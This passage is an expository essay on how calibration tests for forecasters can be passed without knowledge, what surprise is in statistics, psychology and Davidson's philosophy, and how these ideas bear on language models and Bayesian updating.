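On day 7, rain would make the record of 0.5 worse and the record of 0.75 better, and a dry day would do the reverse. The split of 60 to 40 balances the two. To see this, multiply the old error of the drawn forecast by its new miss (1 or 0 for the weather, minus the forecast). The product is positive when the miss adds to the old error and negative when it cancels some of it. Its average over the random draw is

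- if wet: 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.075
- if dry: −0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.075

Nature therefore gains nothing by choosing one over the other. The remaining 0.075 comes from the 0.25 gap between the two forecasts, and a finer grid would shrink both.

Foster and Hart proved that the expected ECE is at most 1/(2N) in the long run for any sequence of weather, and that no method limited to the same grid can guarantee less. With N = 50, the bound is 0.01. It applies only in the long run, and after the eight days above the ECE is still 0.47. The method needs very little randomness. In *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem*, Foster (1999) had already given a method that randomises between neighbouring forecasts, and remarked that the randomisation "only hides the last digit of the forecast".

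The procedure doesn't use barometer readings, the season or any opinion about tomorrow. Foster and Hart suggest calling it "backcasting". Perdomo and Recht (2025) survey a family of such methods in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*. In their simplest example, a tester asks only that the average forecast match the overall frequency of rain. The forecaster can pass by predicting no rain on the first day and afterwards predicting yesterday's weather with complete certainty. After T days, the average forecast and the frequency of rain differ by at most 1/T. If the weather alternates, starting with a wet day, this forecaster is wrong every day but still passes.

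Foster and Hart think their result makes the good calibration records of some public forecasters less mysterious. The website FiveThirtyEight, for example, made 107,962 forecasts of about 10%, and the events happened 9% of the time. Foster and Hart don't suggest that such forecasters balance their errors on purpose, and they note that forecasters also face tests of accuracy, such as the Brier score.

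### Better tests, same result

Calibration is a weak test, but a forecaster who knows nothing can pass stronger ones too. If the weather repeats the pattern dry, dry, wet, wet, a constant forecast of 0.5 is calibrated, even on the odd days and the even days taken separately. The constant forecast fails if the tester also checks the days that follow two dry days, when it always rains. But according to Foster and Vohra's survey, Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra showed in 2003 that for any countable list of such checks, some forecasting scheme passes them all without any knowledge of the weather. The list can include every check that a computer program could carry out.

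Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, went beyond calibration to tests in general. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, and Shmaya (2008), in *Many inspections are manipulable*, then extended the result to tests with no deadline. All three theorems share these conditions:

- Each period has finitely many possible outcomes.
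- Whatever process produces the outcomes, an expert who knows it and reports its true probabilities passes with probability at least 1 − ε.
- The ignorant forecaster knows the test and may randomise.

The theorems differ in what the test may use and when it must decide.

| Theorem | What the test may use | When it decides | Chance that an ignorant forecaster can guarantee on every sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
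| Sandroni | outcomes and next-outcome forecasts | after a fixed number of periods | 1 − ε |
| Olszewski and Sandroni | outcomes and predictions up to the current period | it may fail the forecaster at any period, and passes anyone it never fails | 1 − ε − δ, for any δ > 0 |
| Shmaya | the infinite record of outcomes and next-outcome forecasts | possibly only at infinity | 1 − ε − δ, for any δ > 0 |

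Shmaya also requires the test to be a Borel function. Roughly, this means that the test can be built from conditions on finite stretches of the record using countably many steps of "and", "or" and "not". He showed that, assuming the axiom of choice, there are tests outside this class that a forecaster who knows nothing cannot pass, but nobody could run them.

Sandroni's proof also uses the minimax argument. A forecaster who knew nature's probabilities could pass by reporting them, because the test passes anyone who reports the truth. The minimax argument then implies that a forecaster who doesn't know the probabilities can also pass, by using a randomised strategy. The condition that protects honest experts therefore also makes it possible for ignorant forecasters to pass.

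*Testable Forecasts* (Pomatto, 2019) describes a test that is easy to game. The tester passes anyone who gave the observed weather a higher probability than a benchmark forecast did. Over ten days there are 1,024 possible sequences of wet and dry days. A forecaster who knows the benchmark can pick one sequence at random, give it zero probability, and spread its benchmark probability among the rest. This forecast gives every other sequence a slightly higher probability than the benchmark does, so the forecaster fails only if the chosen sequence occurs, which has a chance of 1 in 1,024.

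### Contingent forecasts

Olszewski and Sandroni also found that a test needs contingent forecasts to screen out ignorant forecasters. A contingent forecast states what one would predict if certain data, not yet seen, were to arrive. For example, on Tuesday a forecaster might give the chance of rain on Thursday if Wednesday is wet. Someone who announces only tomorrow's probability each day never reveals such forecasts, whereas a complete theory contains all of them because it gives a probability of rain after every possible history.

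Their theorem covers future-independent tests. If such a test fails a theory at some point, it must also fail any other theory that made the same predictions up to then, even if the two disagree about what comes later. A test that passes the truth and cannot be gamed must violate this condition, so it needs contingent forecasts as well as next-outcome probabilities.

Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg found such a test in 2006 with the help of an extra assumption from set theory, and Olszewski and Sandroni constructed another in *A nonmanipulable test* (2009). Foster and Vohra describe the idea behind Dekel and Feinberg's test as giving each theory a signature, which is a set of infinite weather sequences to which the theory gives a probability of 1 and very few other theories give any probability. A theory fails if the actual weather falls outside its signature. The tester needs the whole theory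 to work out the signature, including what it predicts after weather that never comes.

A test that can't be gamed must require contingent forecasts, but requiring them is not enough. Olszewski and Sandroni's result and Shmaya's both still hold if the forecaster must also reveal forecasts up to some fixed number of periods ahead. Shmaya's example of a question that looks far enough ahead is whether it will rain on infinitely many days. The tester asks for a new probability every day and passes the forecaster if the answers converge to the truth. An informed expert passes with probability 1, while an ignorant one can't guarantee a chance above 1/2. However, the test never ends. Some tests that can't be gamed fail ignorant forecasters in finite time, but Foster and Vohra warn that this can take extremely long.

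Relaxing other conditions also gives the tester a chance:

- **The possible processes.** The tester may know that the weather follows one of a limited set of processes. Pomatto proved that ignorance is then detectable exactly when some weighted average of those processes makes predictions far from each of them.
- **Computing power.** Foster and Vohra describe a fast test, due to Lance Fortnow and Vohra, that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers. They considered it unlikely that an efficient method for this exists.
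- **Knowledge of the test.** Olszewski and Sandroni showed that no single strategy can pass every future-independent test, so a forecaster who cannot anticipate the test may fail it.
- **A rival.** A tester can tell an informed forecaster from an uninformed one by comparing them, if one of the two really is informed. How far general classes of tests can pick out the better informed of two agents remains open, according to *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026).

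### From the weather to language models

None of these theorems is about language models, so applying them takes some inference. But one lesson carries over directly: a good calibration record, however long, does not by itself show that a model knows anything about what it forecasts.

But a model in an ordinary calibration test can't use the ignorant forecaster's method, because Foster and Hart's procedure requires each outcome before the next forecast. A model with fixed weights that answers trivia questions in separate conversations gets no feedback on which answers were right, so it can't adjust later forecasts to make up for earlier errors. Any calibration it has must come from its training.

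Something similar happens in training, where correcting overconfidence reduces a model's loss even if the model doesn't understand the questions any better. But Foster and Hart's guarantee holds for any weather, including weather designed to defeat the forecaster, while calibration learned in training can be expected to last only if new questions resemble the old ones.

The theorems also assume a forecaster whose only aim is to pass the test, whereas cross-entropy loss rewards more than calibration. Under that loss, Pomatto's trick incurs an infinite penalty if the sequence declared impossible occurs. When wet and dry days alternate, a constant forecast of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 a day, while a model that had learned the pattern would have a loss near zero. A low loss on new text is therefore better evidence of knowledge than calibration is, but it doesn't show how much was left to learn.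 As Foster and Vohra point out, the best achievable loss depends on the process itself, so such scores are good for comparing forecasters but cannot certify that one of them has the true probabilities.

Contingent forecasts are also unusually easy to get from a language model. With fixed weights, a model is nearly a complete theory in Olszewski and Sandroni's sense, at least up to the longest context it can take. A tester can enter a history in which Wednesday was wet, read the forecast for Thursday, then return to Tuesday and enter a dry Wednesday instead. A human forecaster can also answer both questions, but can't forget the first history when considering the second.

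The theorems still formally apply to tests that use hypothetical inputs, because a finite context allows only a limited look ahead. But the ignorant forecaster in the theorems knows the test in advance, while a model usually doesn't know which hypothetical inputs a tester will invent, unless its training data included similar ones. If a tester adds that the barometer has just dropped sharply, the forecast from Foster and Hart's procedure stays the same, but a model that has learned something about weather should change its forecast.

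### Is correcting errors a kind of updating?

Foster and Hart's procedure adjusts its forecasts in response to gaps between what it forecast and what happened, so a long run of wet days would push its forecasts towards 1. If updating meant only that evidence changes later forecasts, the procedure would count as updating.

But the forecasts also depend on things that aren't evidence about the weather. On day 6 in the example, the procedure drew 0.25 and it rained. For day 7 it then chose between 0.5 and 0.75, with an average of 0.6. If it had drawn 0 on day 6 and it had still rained, the choice for day 7 would have been between 0 and 0.25, with an average of 0.2. The two cases differ only in the random draw, which carries no information about rain. Under Bayes' rule, the same prior and the same evidence about rain always lead to the same credence, so the procedure cannot be revising a credence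 in rain by that rule.

The procedure revises a record of its own errors and responds to nothing else. Dawid's Bayesian is almost the reverse, and learns about the weather from every outcome but can't coherently take a bad record as a reason to distrust the next forecast. The procedure's updating can fairly be called thin, because outcomes correct its forecasts without changing any belief about what causes rain. A language model that receives feedback during a conversation could in principle update in either way, or partly in both, and either could leave it well calibrated.

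## What surprise is: improbability, belief change and a state of mind

Foster and Hart's forecasting procedure changes its record of errors after every miss. Whether that counts as being surprised depends on what surprise is. Statisticians and neuroscientists often use the word for a number that measures either how improbable an observation was or how much it changed a belief. For most psychologists, surprise is a state of mind with characteristic causes and effects. Davidson also required an awareness of having been wrong.

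### Surprisal and Bayesian surprise

The surprisal of an event is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster had given it:

surprisal(E) = −log₂ P(E)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. An event with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, one with a probability of 1/4 has 2 bits, and each further halving of the probability adds another bit. The cross-entropy loss used to train language models is surprisal calculated with natural logarithms, so a loss of 4.6 on a token with a probability of 0.01 is equivalent to 6.6 bits. Anyone who has a model's token probabilities can calculate the surprisal of every token, whether or not anything in the model responds to it.

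Suppose someone rolls a 100-sided die that they know to be fair, and gets 37. This result also carries 6.6 bits, as would any other number. But they have learned nothing about the die, so their forecast for the next roll is the same as before.

Bayesian surprise measures how much a belief changes. It is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the posterior and the prior, summed over the hypotheses H:

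Bayesian surprise = Σ_H P(H | E) × log₂ [P(H | E) / P(H)]

The Bayesian surprise for the roll of 37 is zero, because the posterior equals the prior. The coin from the bag is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, so a tail on the first flip has a probability of 1/4 and a surprisal of 2 bits. The tail raises the credence in "fair" from 1/2 to 1, so the Bayesian surprise is 1 × log₂(1 ÷ 1/2) = 1 bit.

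The other bit is the randomness of a fair coin. By Bayes' rule, P(H | E) / P(H) equals P(E | H) / P(E). Taking logarithms and averaging over the posterior gives

surprisal = Bayesian surprise + Σ_H P(H | E) × [−log₂ P(E | H)]

The last term is the surprisal the event would still have had if the forecaster had already known which hypothesis was right, averaged over the hypotheses and weighted by the forecaster's updated beliefs.

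| Observation | Surprisal (bits) | Bayesian surprise | Remaining randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 on a known fair die | 6.64 | 0 | 6.64 |
| head on the first flip | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| tail on the first flip | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| tail after three heads | 4.17 | 3.17 | 1 |

When the set of possible outcomes is countable, the remaining randomness can't be negative, so Bayesian surprise never exceeds surprisal. Evidence that moves a belief by 3 bits must have had a probability of 1/8 or less. But improbable evidence need not move a belief, as the die shows. Expectations can also change on a schedule, without any evidence. If someone knows that a new coin comes out of the bag after every tenth flip, they will discard what they learned about the old coin before making the eleventh flip, although nothing improbable has happened.

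If a forecaster is calibrated, their average surprisal matches what their probabilities imply. On days when a forecaster gives rain a 90% chance, they should expect an average surprisal of 0.47 bits, which is what they get if it rains on 90% of those days. If it rains on only 60% of them, the average is 1.42 bits.

### Eighteen definitions

Surprisal and Bayesian surprise are two of many proposed definitions of surprise. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares 18 and sorts them into four categories.

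| Category | Example | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | surprisal | how improbable the observation was |
| Change-point detection | Bayes factor surprise | how much better the observation fits a changed world than the present one |
| Confidence-corrected | confidence-corrected surprise | how badly the observation fits the current belief, with more weight on firmly held beliefs |
| Information gain | Bayesian surprise | how far the belief moved |

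Earlier writers had called the information-gain measures "enlightenment" and all the others "puzzlement". Modirshanechi and colleagues also define Bayesian surprise with the prior and posterior swapped. Both versions are zero when an observation changes nothing, but theirs is infinite for the first tail, because that tail reduces the credence in one hypothesis to 0.

The change-point category matters when the forecaster's hypotheses are wrong. In the earlier example of the frozen rule, somebody swaps the coin for a two-headed one after the first tail. The rule still gives each flip a 1/2 chance of heads, so each of the next fifty heads has a surprisal of exactly 1 bit, like any flip of a fair coin. The Bayesian surprise is zero every time. Neither number, taken flip by flip, shows that something is wrong.

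Bayes factor surprise does. It divides the probability of the observation if the world has just changed by its probability if it hasn't. For a head this is 3/4 (the chance with a fresh coin from the bag) divided by 1/2, or 1.5, so every head counts slightly in favour of a swap. Modirshanechi and colleagues proved that for a learner who expects occasional changes, exact Bayesian updating amounts to mixing two beliefs. One carries on from the old belief, and the other starts again from the original prior. The weight on starting again is

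γ = mS / (1 + mS), with m = p_c / (1 − p_c)

where S is the Bayes factor surprise and p_c is the chance of a change at each step. If the learner allows a 1% chance before each flip that someone has drawn a new coin from the bag, the first head after the tail gives a weight of only 1.5%. But the effect builds up. The credence in "two-headed" passes 1/2 at the seventh head in a row and reaches 91% at the tenth.

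Here a measure of surprise, S, appears in the formula for ideal updating. It doesn't follow that an ideal updater has a state of surprise, because a program can reach the same credences without calculating S, by applying Bayes' rule to a longer list of hypotheses.

Experiments can't always separate these measures. If two measures always rank observations in the same order, they can explain the same things about a brain signal. This is true of surprisal and 1 − P(E), another common measure. It is also true of surprisal and Bayes factor surprise when all outcomes are equally likely after a change, as they are in most of the experiments that Modirshanechi and colleagues list.

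None of these numbers quite matches what people ordinarily find surprising. The philosopher Adam Morton (2014), in *surprise*, gives the example of an old light bulb with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in any given month. Its failure has a surprisal of about 10 bits, but everyone knew it would fail eventually, and there is nothing to investigate. If its replacement starts to blink as if in Morse code, people have good reason to look for an explanation. Morton adds that a new bulb that flashes once and dies is also surprising, even if that is more probable than the old one failing on that particular day.

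Bayesian surprise accounts for the bulb example better, since only the new bulb's odd behaviour changes anyone's view of what is going on. Another of Morton's examples is harder for it. The staff of a coffee shop always wear blue shoes, and one of them explains that they do it to annoy the boss. The boss has been nicer lately, so they may stop. Green shoes are now less improbable than before, but they raise more questions, such as whether the staff have made peace with the boss. For Morton, surprise is the emotion that prompts inquiry, and the amount of inquiry an event calls for need not increase with its improbability.

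### Separating surprise from updating in the brain

In most experiments, the improbable events are also the ones people should learn from, so it is hard to tell whether a response is to an event's improbability or to the need to learn from it. O'Reilly, Schüffelgen and colleagues (2013), in *Dissociable effects of surprise and model update in parietal and anterior cingulate*, designed a task that separates the two.

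Seventeen volunteers watched a cross in the middle of a screen. On each trial, a dot appeared for 350 milliseconds on a circle around the cross, and they had to look at it as fast as they could. The dots clustered in one region for 10 to 20 trials, so people could learn where to expect them. Then the cluster jumped to an unrelated place, and the dots changed colour to mark the move. On a quarter of all trials, a grey dot instead appeared at a random point on the circle. The volunteers knew that grey dots did not help predict where later dots would appear.

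A grey dot in an unexpected place is therefore improbable but uninformative, like a roll of the die. The first dot of a new colour is also improbable, but it makes the old expectation outdated.

People's eyes took longer to reach the target in both cases, with no significant difference between the two. On the trial after the first dot of a new run, they reached a target in the new region at normal speed, so one dot had been enough to move their expectation. On the trial after a grey dot, they took 408 milliseconds to reach a target in the old region, against 402 on an ordinary trial, so they had evidently not started to expect dots where the grey one had been. Grey dots that landed in the expected region caused no delay, which suggests that the location slowed people down rather than the colour.

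O'Reilly and colleagues ran a Bayesian learner on the same sequence of dots. For each trial, they calculated the surprisal of the dot's location and measured updating as the divergence between the learner's predictions before and after the dot. Modirshanechi and colleagues call this divergence postdictive surprise, because it compares predictions rather than beliefs about hidden causes. Surprisal and updating shared only about 15% of their variance, so O'Reilly and colleagues could estimate their effects separately.

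| | Surprisal | Updating |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach the target | longer | longer |
| Pupil | wider, about 0.5 to 0.9 seconds after the dot | narrower, about 0.7 to 1.2 seconds after the dot |
| Main brain region | posterior parietal cortex | anterior cingulate cortex |

The posterior parietal cortex, towards the top and back of the brain, helps to plan eye movements. The more active it was, the longer people took to reach an unexpected target, as would be expected if it was reprogramming the movement. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, didn't predict how long they took. It rose on the first trial of a new run but not for grey dots, and showed no detectable effect of surprisal (p = 0.61). Surprise and updating weren't completely separate, since a second parietal area responded to both, though more strongly to updating.

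The pupil result was unexpected because earlier theories linked learning to a wider pupil. O'Reilly and colleagues found the same opposite effects in 18 people who did a version of the task without moving their eyes. They suggest that in earlier experiments the pupil was responding to uncertainty. A change usually leaves people less sure of what to expect, but here they could tell at once from the new colour that the old region had been replaced, and from the dot roughly where the new one was.

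The experiment is good evidence that people can register an improbable event without changing their expectations, and that the two processes have different measurable effects. It is weaker evidence about what each brain region does, because imaging shows that activity in the anterior cingulate accompanies updating but doesn't show that the activity causes it. On the first trial of a run, people also dropped an old expectation and formed a new one at once, so the activity could reflect either process. The colours also indicated whether the world had changed, as surprise might normally do. Nobody had to infer the change from an odd location, so the results don't show whether surprise usually triggers updating when there is no such label.

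### What happens in a surprised person

The psychologists Wulf-Uwe Meyer, Rainer Reisenzein and Achim Schützwohl proposed in 1997 that surprise normally triggers updating through a chain of steps. *Surprise*, by Reisenzein, Meyer and Niepel, sets out this account, known as the cognitive-evolutionary model.

This account starts from schemas, the informal theories people hold about objects, situations and sequences of events. It proposes that an innate mechanism constantly and unconsciously compares the schemas in use with incoming information. While the two agree, people act mostly automatically. When they disagree, the mechanism generates a signal that grows with the discrepancy. A strong enough signal interrupts what the person is doing, shifts their attention to the unexpected event and produces the feeling of surprise.

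Suppose Mary is in her office waiting for Bob. There is a knock, and Bill walks in. Mary stops what she is doing and looks at him. She may check that it really is Bill, wonder why he has come, consider whether this is good or bad news, and decide whether she needs to respond. Then she revises whatever belief was wrong. Once she has worked out an explanation, she stores it with the schema, so the next unexpected visit from Bill will take less thought.

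Mary could be just as surprised to see Bill if she had been expecting nobody but believed he was at a conference abroad. She would have made no forecast about who would knock, but his arrival would still conflict with that belief. A test that looks for surprise only where a system has stated a prediction could therefore miss some of it.

Much of the evidence comes from experiments that repeat something until people take it for granted and then change it. *The Cognitive-Evolutionary Model of Surprise* (Reisenzein, Horstmann and Schützwohl, 2017) reviews the results. Researchers have switched a speaker's voice from male to female, ended a series of faces with a secretly taken photograph of the participant, and had people leave the laboratory through the door they came in by, which now opened onto a strange room. Such changes reliably surprise most people and slow their responses on whatever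 task they are doing. When the same change has already happened during the repetitions, people report no surprise.

The review finds good evidence that surprise interrupts what people are doing and shifts their attention. People often, but not always, then analyze the cause and revise their schema. The textbook expression of surprise, with raised eyebrows and an open mouth, is rare, and nobody knows why.

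In one of the reviewed studies, people answered quiz questions, rated how certain they were of their answers, and then saw the solutions. The more unexpected a solution was, judging by those ratings, the more surprise they reported, with an average correlation within each person of 0.78. This finding doesn't require people to have been well calibrated, since an overconfident person would still be surprised by unexpected solutions, only more often.

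According to Reisenzein and colleagues, people update their beliefs only when new information is unexpected. But under Bayes' rule, an expected result can change a belief too, as the first head does with the coin from the bag. Perhaps people make small adjustments all the time and larger ones after a surprise. In that case, a slight shift in someone's expectations would be weak evidence that they had been surprised.

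### A checklist of roles

Reisenzein and colleagues define surprise as the signal itself, on the grounds that it causes everything else in the chain. This makes it possible to ask whether a system that isn't a person has a state with the same functional role. Such a state would do the following:

1. **Depend on expectation.** The same event produces the state when the system expected something else, and doesn't when the system expected the event. A firmer expectation produces a stronger state.
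2. **Carry a general message.** The state registers that an expectation has failed, whatever the expectation was about, in a form that many parts of the system can use.
3. **Interrupt.** It halts or delays what the system was doing.
4. **Redirect attention.** More processing goes to the unexpected event and less to everything else.
5. **Start an analysis.** The system checks the discrepancy and looks for its cause.
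6. **Lead to revision.** If the analysis supports it, the system changes the beliefs behind the failed expectation.

The last item, belief revision, is conditional. O'Reilly's volunteers were right not to change their beliefs after a grey dot, so a system that stops, looks and then keeps its beliefs may have been surprised. Machine A, the Bayesian coin forecaster, revises its beliefs perfectly but has none of the other items, since it takes the same steps whether it gave the result a high or low probability. Foster and Hart's procedure handles large and small misses the same way except in the arithmetic, and it never looks for a cause.

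Some reactions look like surprise but don't depend on expectation. A pistol shot makes people blink and hunch their shoulders even if someone has announced it. This is the startle reflex, which begins about 40 milliseconds after the noise, while surprise takes at least 200 to 300. People also turn towards the sound of their own name, whether or not they expected to hear it. So a shift of attention isn't enough to show surprise. A tester has to repeat the event when the system expects it and see whether the reaction disappears.

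The items also have to be causally linked. If a system detects a discrepancy and then changes its beliefs, the detection may have caused the change, or the same evidence may have caused both separately. The only way to be sure is to block the detection signal while leaving the evidence in place, which is hard to do in people.

The account doesn't specify how many of the six items are enough for a state to count as surprise. Requiring all six every time would be odd, since people often skip the analysis. The first two seem the hardest to give up, because a state that doesn't depend on expectation isn't surprise, and one that only a single fixed response can use is closer to a reflex.

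### The feeling, and whether surprise is an emotion

In this account, the feeling of surprise may simply be what it is like to be aware of the discrepancy signal, or it may also include some awareness of being interrupted. Reisenzein and colleagues call the evidence for the first idea indirect and note that interference with what people are doing also influences the surprise they report.

In the model, the feeling of surprise has two functions. It alerts the person that something doesn't fit, when routine processing is no longer reliable, and it makes them curious enough to investigate. One could test a machine for something that serves these functions. The model assumes that a strong signal becomes conscious in people but doesn't explain why, so it leaves open whether the machine would feel anything.

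Psychologists still measure surprise mainly by asking people how surprised they are, often on a scale from 0 to 10. They regard this as the most sensitive measure because the facial and bodily signs appear only some of the time and correlate poorly with one another. The method assumes that people have access to the state they are rating, and whether a language model has such access is one of the disputed questions about these systems.

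Researchers disagree about whether surprise is an emotion, mainly because it is neither pleasant nor unpleasant in itself. An unexpected present is pleasant, an unexpected failure is unpleasant, and an unexpected answer to a quiz question may be neither. Joy and fear involve judging that something is good or bad for oneself, whereas surprise seems to require only comparing an event with a belief. Some researchers reply that failed predictions always feel slightly bad. The 2017 review finds no convincing evidence for this, and adds that even if they did, the bad feeling could be an effect of surprise rather than a part of it.

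On the other side, surprise is part of disappointment and relief, which everyone accepts as emotions, and most emotions are stronger when their causes are unexpected. Theorists who believe in a small set of basic emotions, each evolved to solve a recurring problem, often include surprise. Reisenzein and colleagues also point out that the mechanism that compares events with beliefs may work much like the one that compares events with desires.

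Morton counts surprise as an emotion for a different reason. Surprise can call up more resources than correcting a belief would need, and they may not suit the occasion. Morton once opened the door to find a friend about to knock, greeted the friend by name, and only then jumped back, short of breath, when there was no false belief left to correct.

The story illustrates how the reaction can fail to match the belief, but the checklist doesn't depend on which theory of emotion is right. If an emotion has to be good or bad for someone, a system without desires could still meet all six items and so have surprise in the functional sense without having an emotion.

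### Davidson's argument

Davidson's essay *Rational Animals* sets a stricter standard. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A creature that has any thoughts at all, including desires and intentions, has beliefs.
2. A creature that has beliefs can be surprised.
3. To be surprised is, among other things, to come to believe that one's earlier belief was false. This is a belief about a belief, so it requires the concept of belief.
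4. The concept of belief includes the idea that a belief can be true or false whatever the believer thinks, so it requires the concept of objective truth.
5. Only creatures that communicate in language have the concept of objective truth.

It follows that only creatures with language have thoughts, and that only they can be surprised.

Davidson supported the first premise by arguing that beliefs come in networks. When a dog chasing a cat barks up an oak tree, people say the dog thinks the cat went up the tree. But to have a belief about a tree, Davidson argued, the dog would need many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow and burn, and nobody knows how to tell whether it has them. He offered only an analogy for the last premise. Someone bolted to one spot can't judge how far away many objects are, but someone who can move can view them from two places and triangulate. Similarly,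 two creatures who talk about the same object can each discover that their own view of it is only a view. Davidson admitted he couldn't show that this was the only way to arrive at the idea of objective truth.

The third premise conflicts with the psychological account. Reisenzein and colleagues describe the discrepancy signal as "nonpropositional", more like a sensation than a thought. The mechanism compares a belief with new information, but it doesn't need to represent the belief as a belief, just as a thermostat doesn't need the concept of temperature. Davidson could answer that this isn't surprise in his sense, and he did allow that a creature without beliefs might be startled. But the psychologists' surprise isn't startle either, since startle doesn't depend on expectations. Davidson's contrast between being startled and being surprised omits a middle case, in which a system detects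 that an expectation has failed and responds to the failure without having any thoughts about its own beliefs.

Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, raises a different objection, that "concept of belief" can mean more than one thing. In a demanding sense, it means understanding that someone else can have false beliefs. By the standard tests, children acquire this at around four. But two- and three-year-olds say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and it is hard to deny that they believe what they say. So having beliefs doesn't require the concept in this sense, and the argument fails. Some newer tests, which don't rely on speech, suggest that infants understand false beliefs before they can talk. If they do, the concept doesn't require language, and the argument still fails.

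In an undemanding sense, to have the concept of belief is just to appreciate that the world can differ from how one takes it to be. Roskies thinks Davidson had this sense in mind, and accepts that surprise would be good evidence that a creature has the concept. But Roskies argues that infants have the concept in this sense. In an experiment by the psychologist Karen Wynn, five-month-olds watched a toy go behind a screen, followed by a second toy. When the screen came down, they looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Roskies takes this to show that creatures without language can be surprised when the world doesn't match their own picture of it.

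Longer looking is good evidence for the first and fourth items on the checklist, because it depends on what the infants expected and it directs their attention. It is much weaker evidence that they grasped that an earlier belief was false, because a mechanism that only detected discrepancies would produce the same result. A defender of Davidson can therefore say that the infants have only the middle case.

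However, that defence casts doubt on the second premise, that every creature with beliefs must be capable of surprise. If surprise requires a thought about one's own beliefs, a creature might correct its beliefs whenever they failed and yet never be surprised, because it never reflected that it had been wrong. Davidson needs a kind of surprise that all believers are capable of and that also requires language. Roskies concludes that the premises are all true only if "concept of belief" changes its meaning partway through, and then the conclusion doesn't follow.

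The triangulation analogy has problems of its own. Roskies points out that two creatures could attend to the same object and respond to each other through actions, without speech. And someone can learn from another person's point of view that there is an objective world only if they already take that person to be part of it.

Davidson discussed a case that shows how much depends on language in his view. The philosopher Donald Weiss imagined Arthur, a "superdog" from another planet who has hatched alone on Earth and has no language. Arthur heats a piece of metal and tries to hammer it, but it won't bend. He tries again, paces about, and then sits still for fifteen minutes. Suddenly he leaps up, builds a much bigger fire, and succeeds. Davidson agreed that the question was whether Arthur was surprised, and that if he was, he had beliefs and could reflect on them. But he thought Weiss's description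 of the scene already assumed the answer.

Arthur does very well on the checklist. A failed expectation interrupts him, holds his attention, and leads him to a new and better idea about the metal. It would take a very strong argument to show that Arthur's inability to talk rules out surprise here, and Davidson conceded that his own argument had a gap at exactly this point.

### A system that has language

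Most of the debate has been about creatures that react to failed predictions but can't talk about them. Language models, by contrast, can produce sentences about having been wrong, but it is unclear whether failed predictions contribute to those sentences.

Davidson's argument doesn't exclude them. It holds that thought requires language, but he also wrote that linguistic communication is enough to show that a creature grasps the contrast between what is believed and what is the case. In the same essay he left open whether the only thing preventing computers from being rational is "their genesis", meaning how they came to exist.

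But producing fluent sentences may not be communication in Davidson's sense, which requires speakers to understand each other. To do that, they must be able to think about the same things and know that they share a world. A sceptic can object that a model trained on text has had access only to descriptions of that world. The objection is weaker when a model works with a person on a shared task, such as repairing a program that both can run, because both respond to the program and either can turn out to be wrong about it. Still, anyone who doubts that models understand language will doubt that they meet Davidson's condition, so his argument can't settle the matter by itself.

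Suppose a language model tries to open a file, gets an error message, and writes that it had wrongly assumed the file was there. This sentence expresses the contrast between earlier and current belief that Davidson thought surprise required. If a person wrote it, we would normally take it as a report that the error had surprised them. The model might have written it for a similar reason, because the failed expectation produced a state that led it to check the assumption and give it up. Or it might have written it because such sentences often follow error messages in its training text, in which case it would have written much the same thing even if it had expected the error.

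## When calibration implies updating

A forecaster who gives a 0.3 chance of rain every morning is calibrated if it rains on 30% of days, but never updates. A tester can rule this forecaster out by checking calibration separately after each possible history, because only a forecaster who responds to the evidence can pass that check.

Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of two kinds of bent coin. One kind lands heads 80% of the time and the other 20%. Someone draws a coin without knowing which kind it is, flips it several times, then puts it back and draws again. Before each flip, a forecaster gives the chance of heads.

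A forecaster who always says 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, because over many coins half of all flips come up heads. But look only at the flips that follow three heads from a newly drawn coin. A coin of the first kind starts with three heads with a probability of 0.8³ = 0.512, and a coin of the other kind with 0.2³ = 0.008. By Bayes' rule, the credence that the coin favours heads should now be 0.512/0.520, or about 0.985. The chance of a fourth head is therefore

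0.985 × 0.8 + 0.015 × 0.2 = 0.79

and the constant forecaster is still saying 0.5.

Calibration given the history requires that, for every history h that can occur,

forecast after h = P(heads | h)

The right-hand side is the Bayesian prediction, so anyone who is calibrated in this sense gives the Bayesian prediction after every history. Intermediate versions of calibration use only part of the history. For example, a forecaster who looks only at the last flip can say 0.68 after a head and 0.32 after a tail, and will be right about how often heads follows each. But after two tails and then a head, the coin probably favours tails, so 0.68 is too high.

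| Calibration checked given | A forecaster who passes | Forecast after tail, tail, head |
|---|---|---|
| the forecast alone | always says 0.5 | 0.5 |
| the last flip | says 0.68 after a head, 0.32 after a tail | 0.68 |
| the whole history | gives the Bayesian prediction | 0.32 |

This determines the forecasts but not how to compute them. A clerk who has never heard of bent coins could keep a separate tally of what follows each history. After watching enough coins, the clerk would find that 79% of those that start with three heads land heads again. But there are more than a million possible histories of 20 flips, so the tallies soon become unmanageable. It is much easier to track only the difference between the number of heads and the number of tails, which is enough because each head multiplies the odds on the first kind of coin by 4 and each tail divides them by 4. Any method that gets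 all the forecasts right must store that difference in some form or be able to recompute it from the record.

The theorems about ignorant forecasters don't contradict this. They concern a single long sequence, in which each complete history occurs only once, so a tester has to use coarser checks. Here the tester can keep drawing new coins until the same history has occurred many times, and see what follows it each time.

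### Why predicting text rewards updating

Cross-entropy loss is lowest when each forecast equals the probability of the next token given everything before it. After three heads, the constant forecaster, who always says 0.5, has an expected loss of 0.693 on the next flip, compared with 0.513 for a forecaster who says 0.79. Training therefore favours calibration given the history, which requires a network to track the evidence that past tokens give about their source.

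The theorem of Błasiok and colleagues links low loss to ordinary calibration, but it covers only smooth adjustments of a network's outputs. Correcting the forecast after some kinds of history but not others may require the network to compute something new, so the theorem may not show that training will achieve this.

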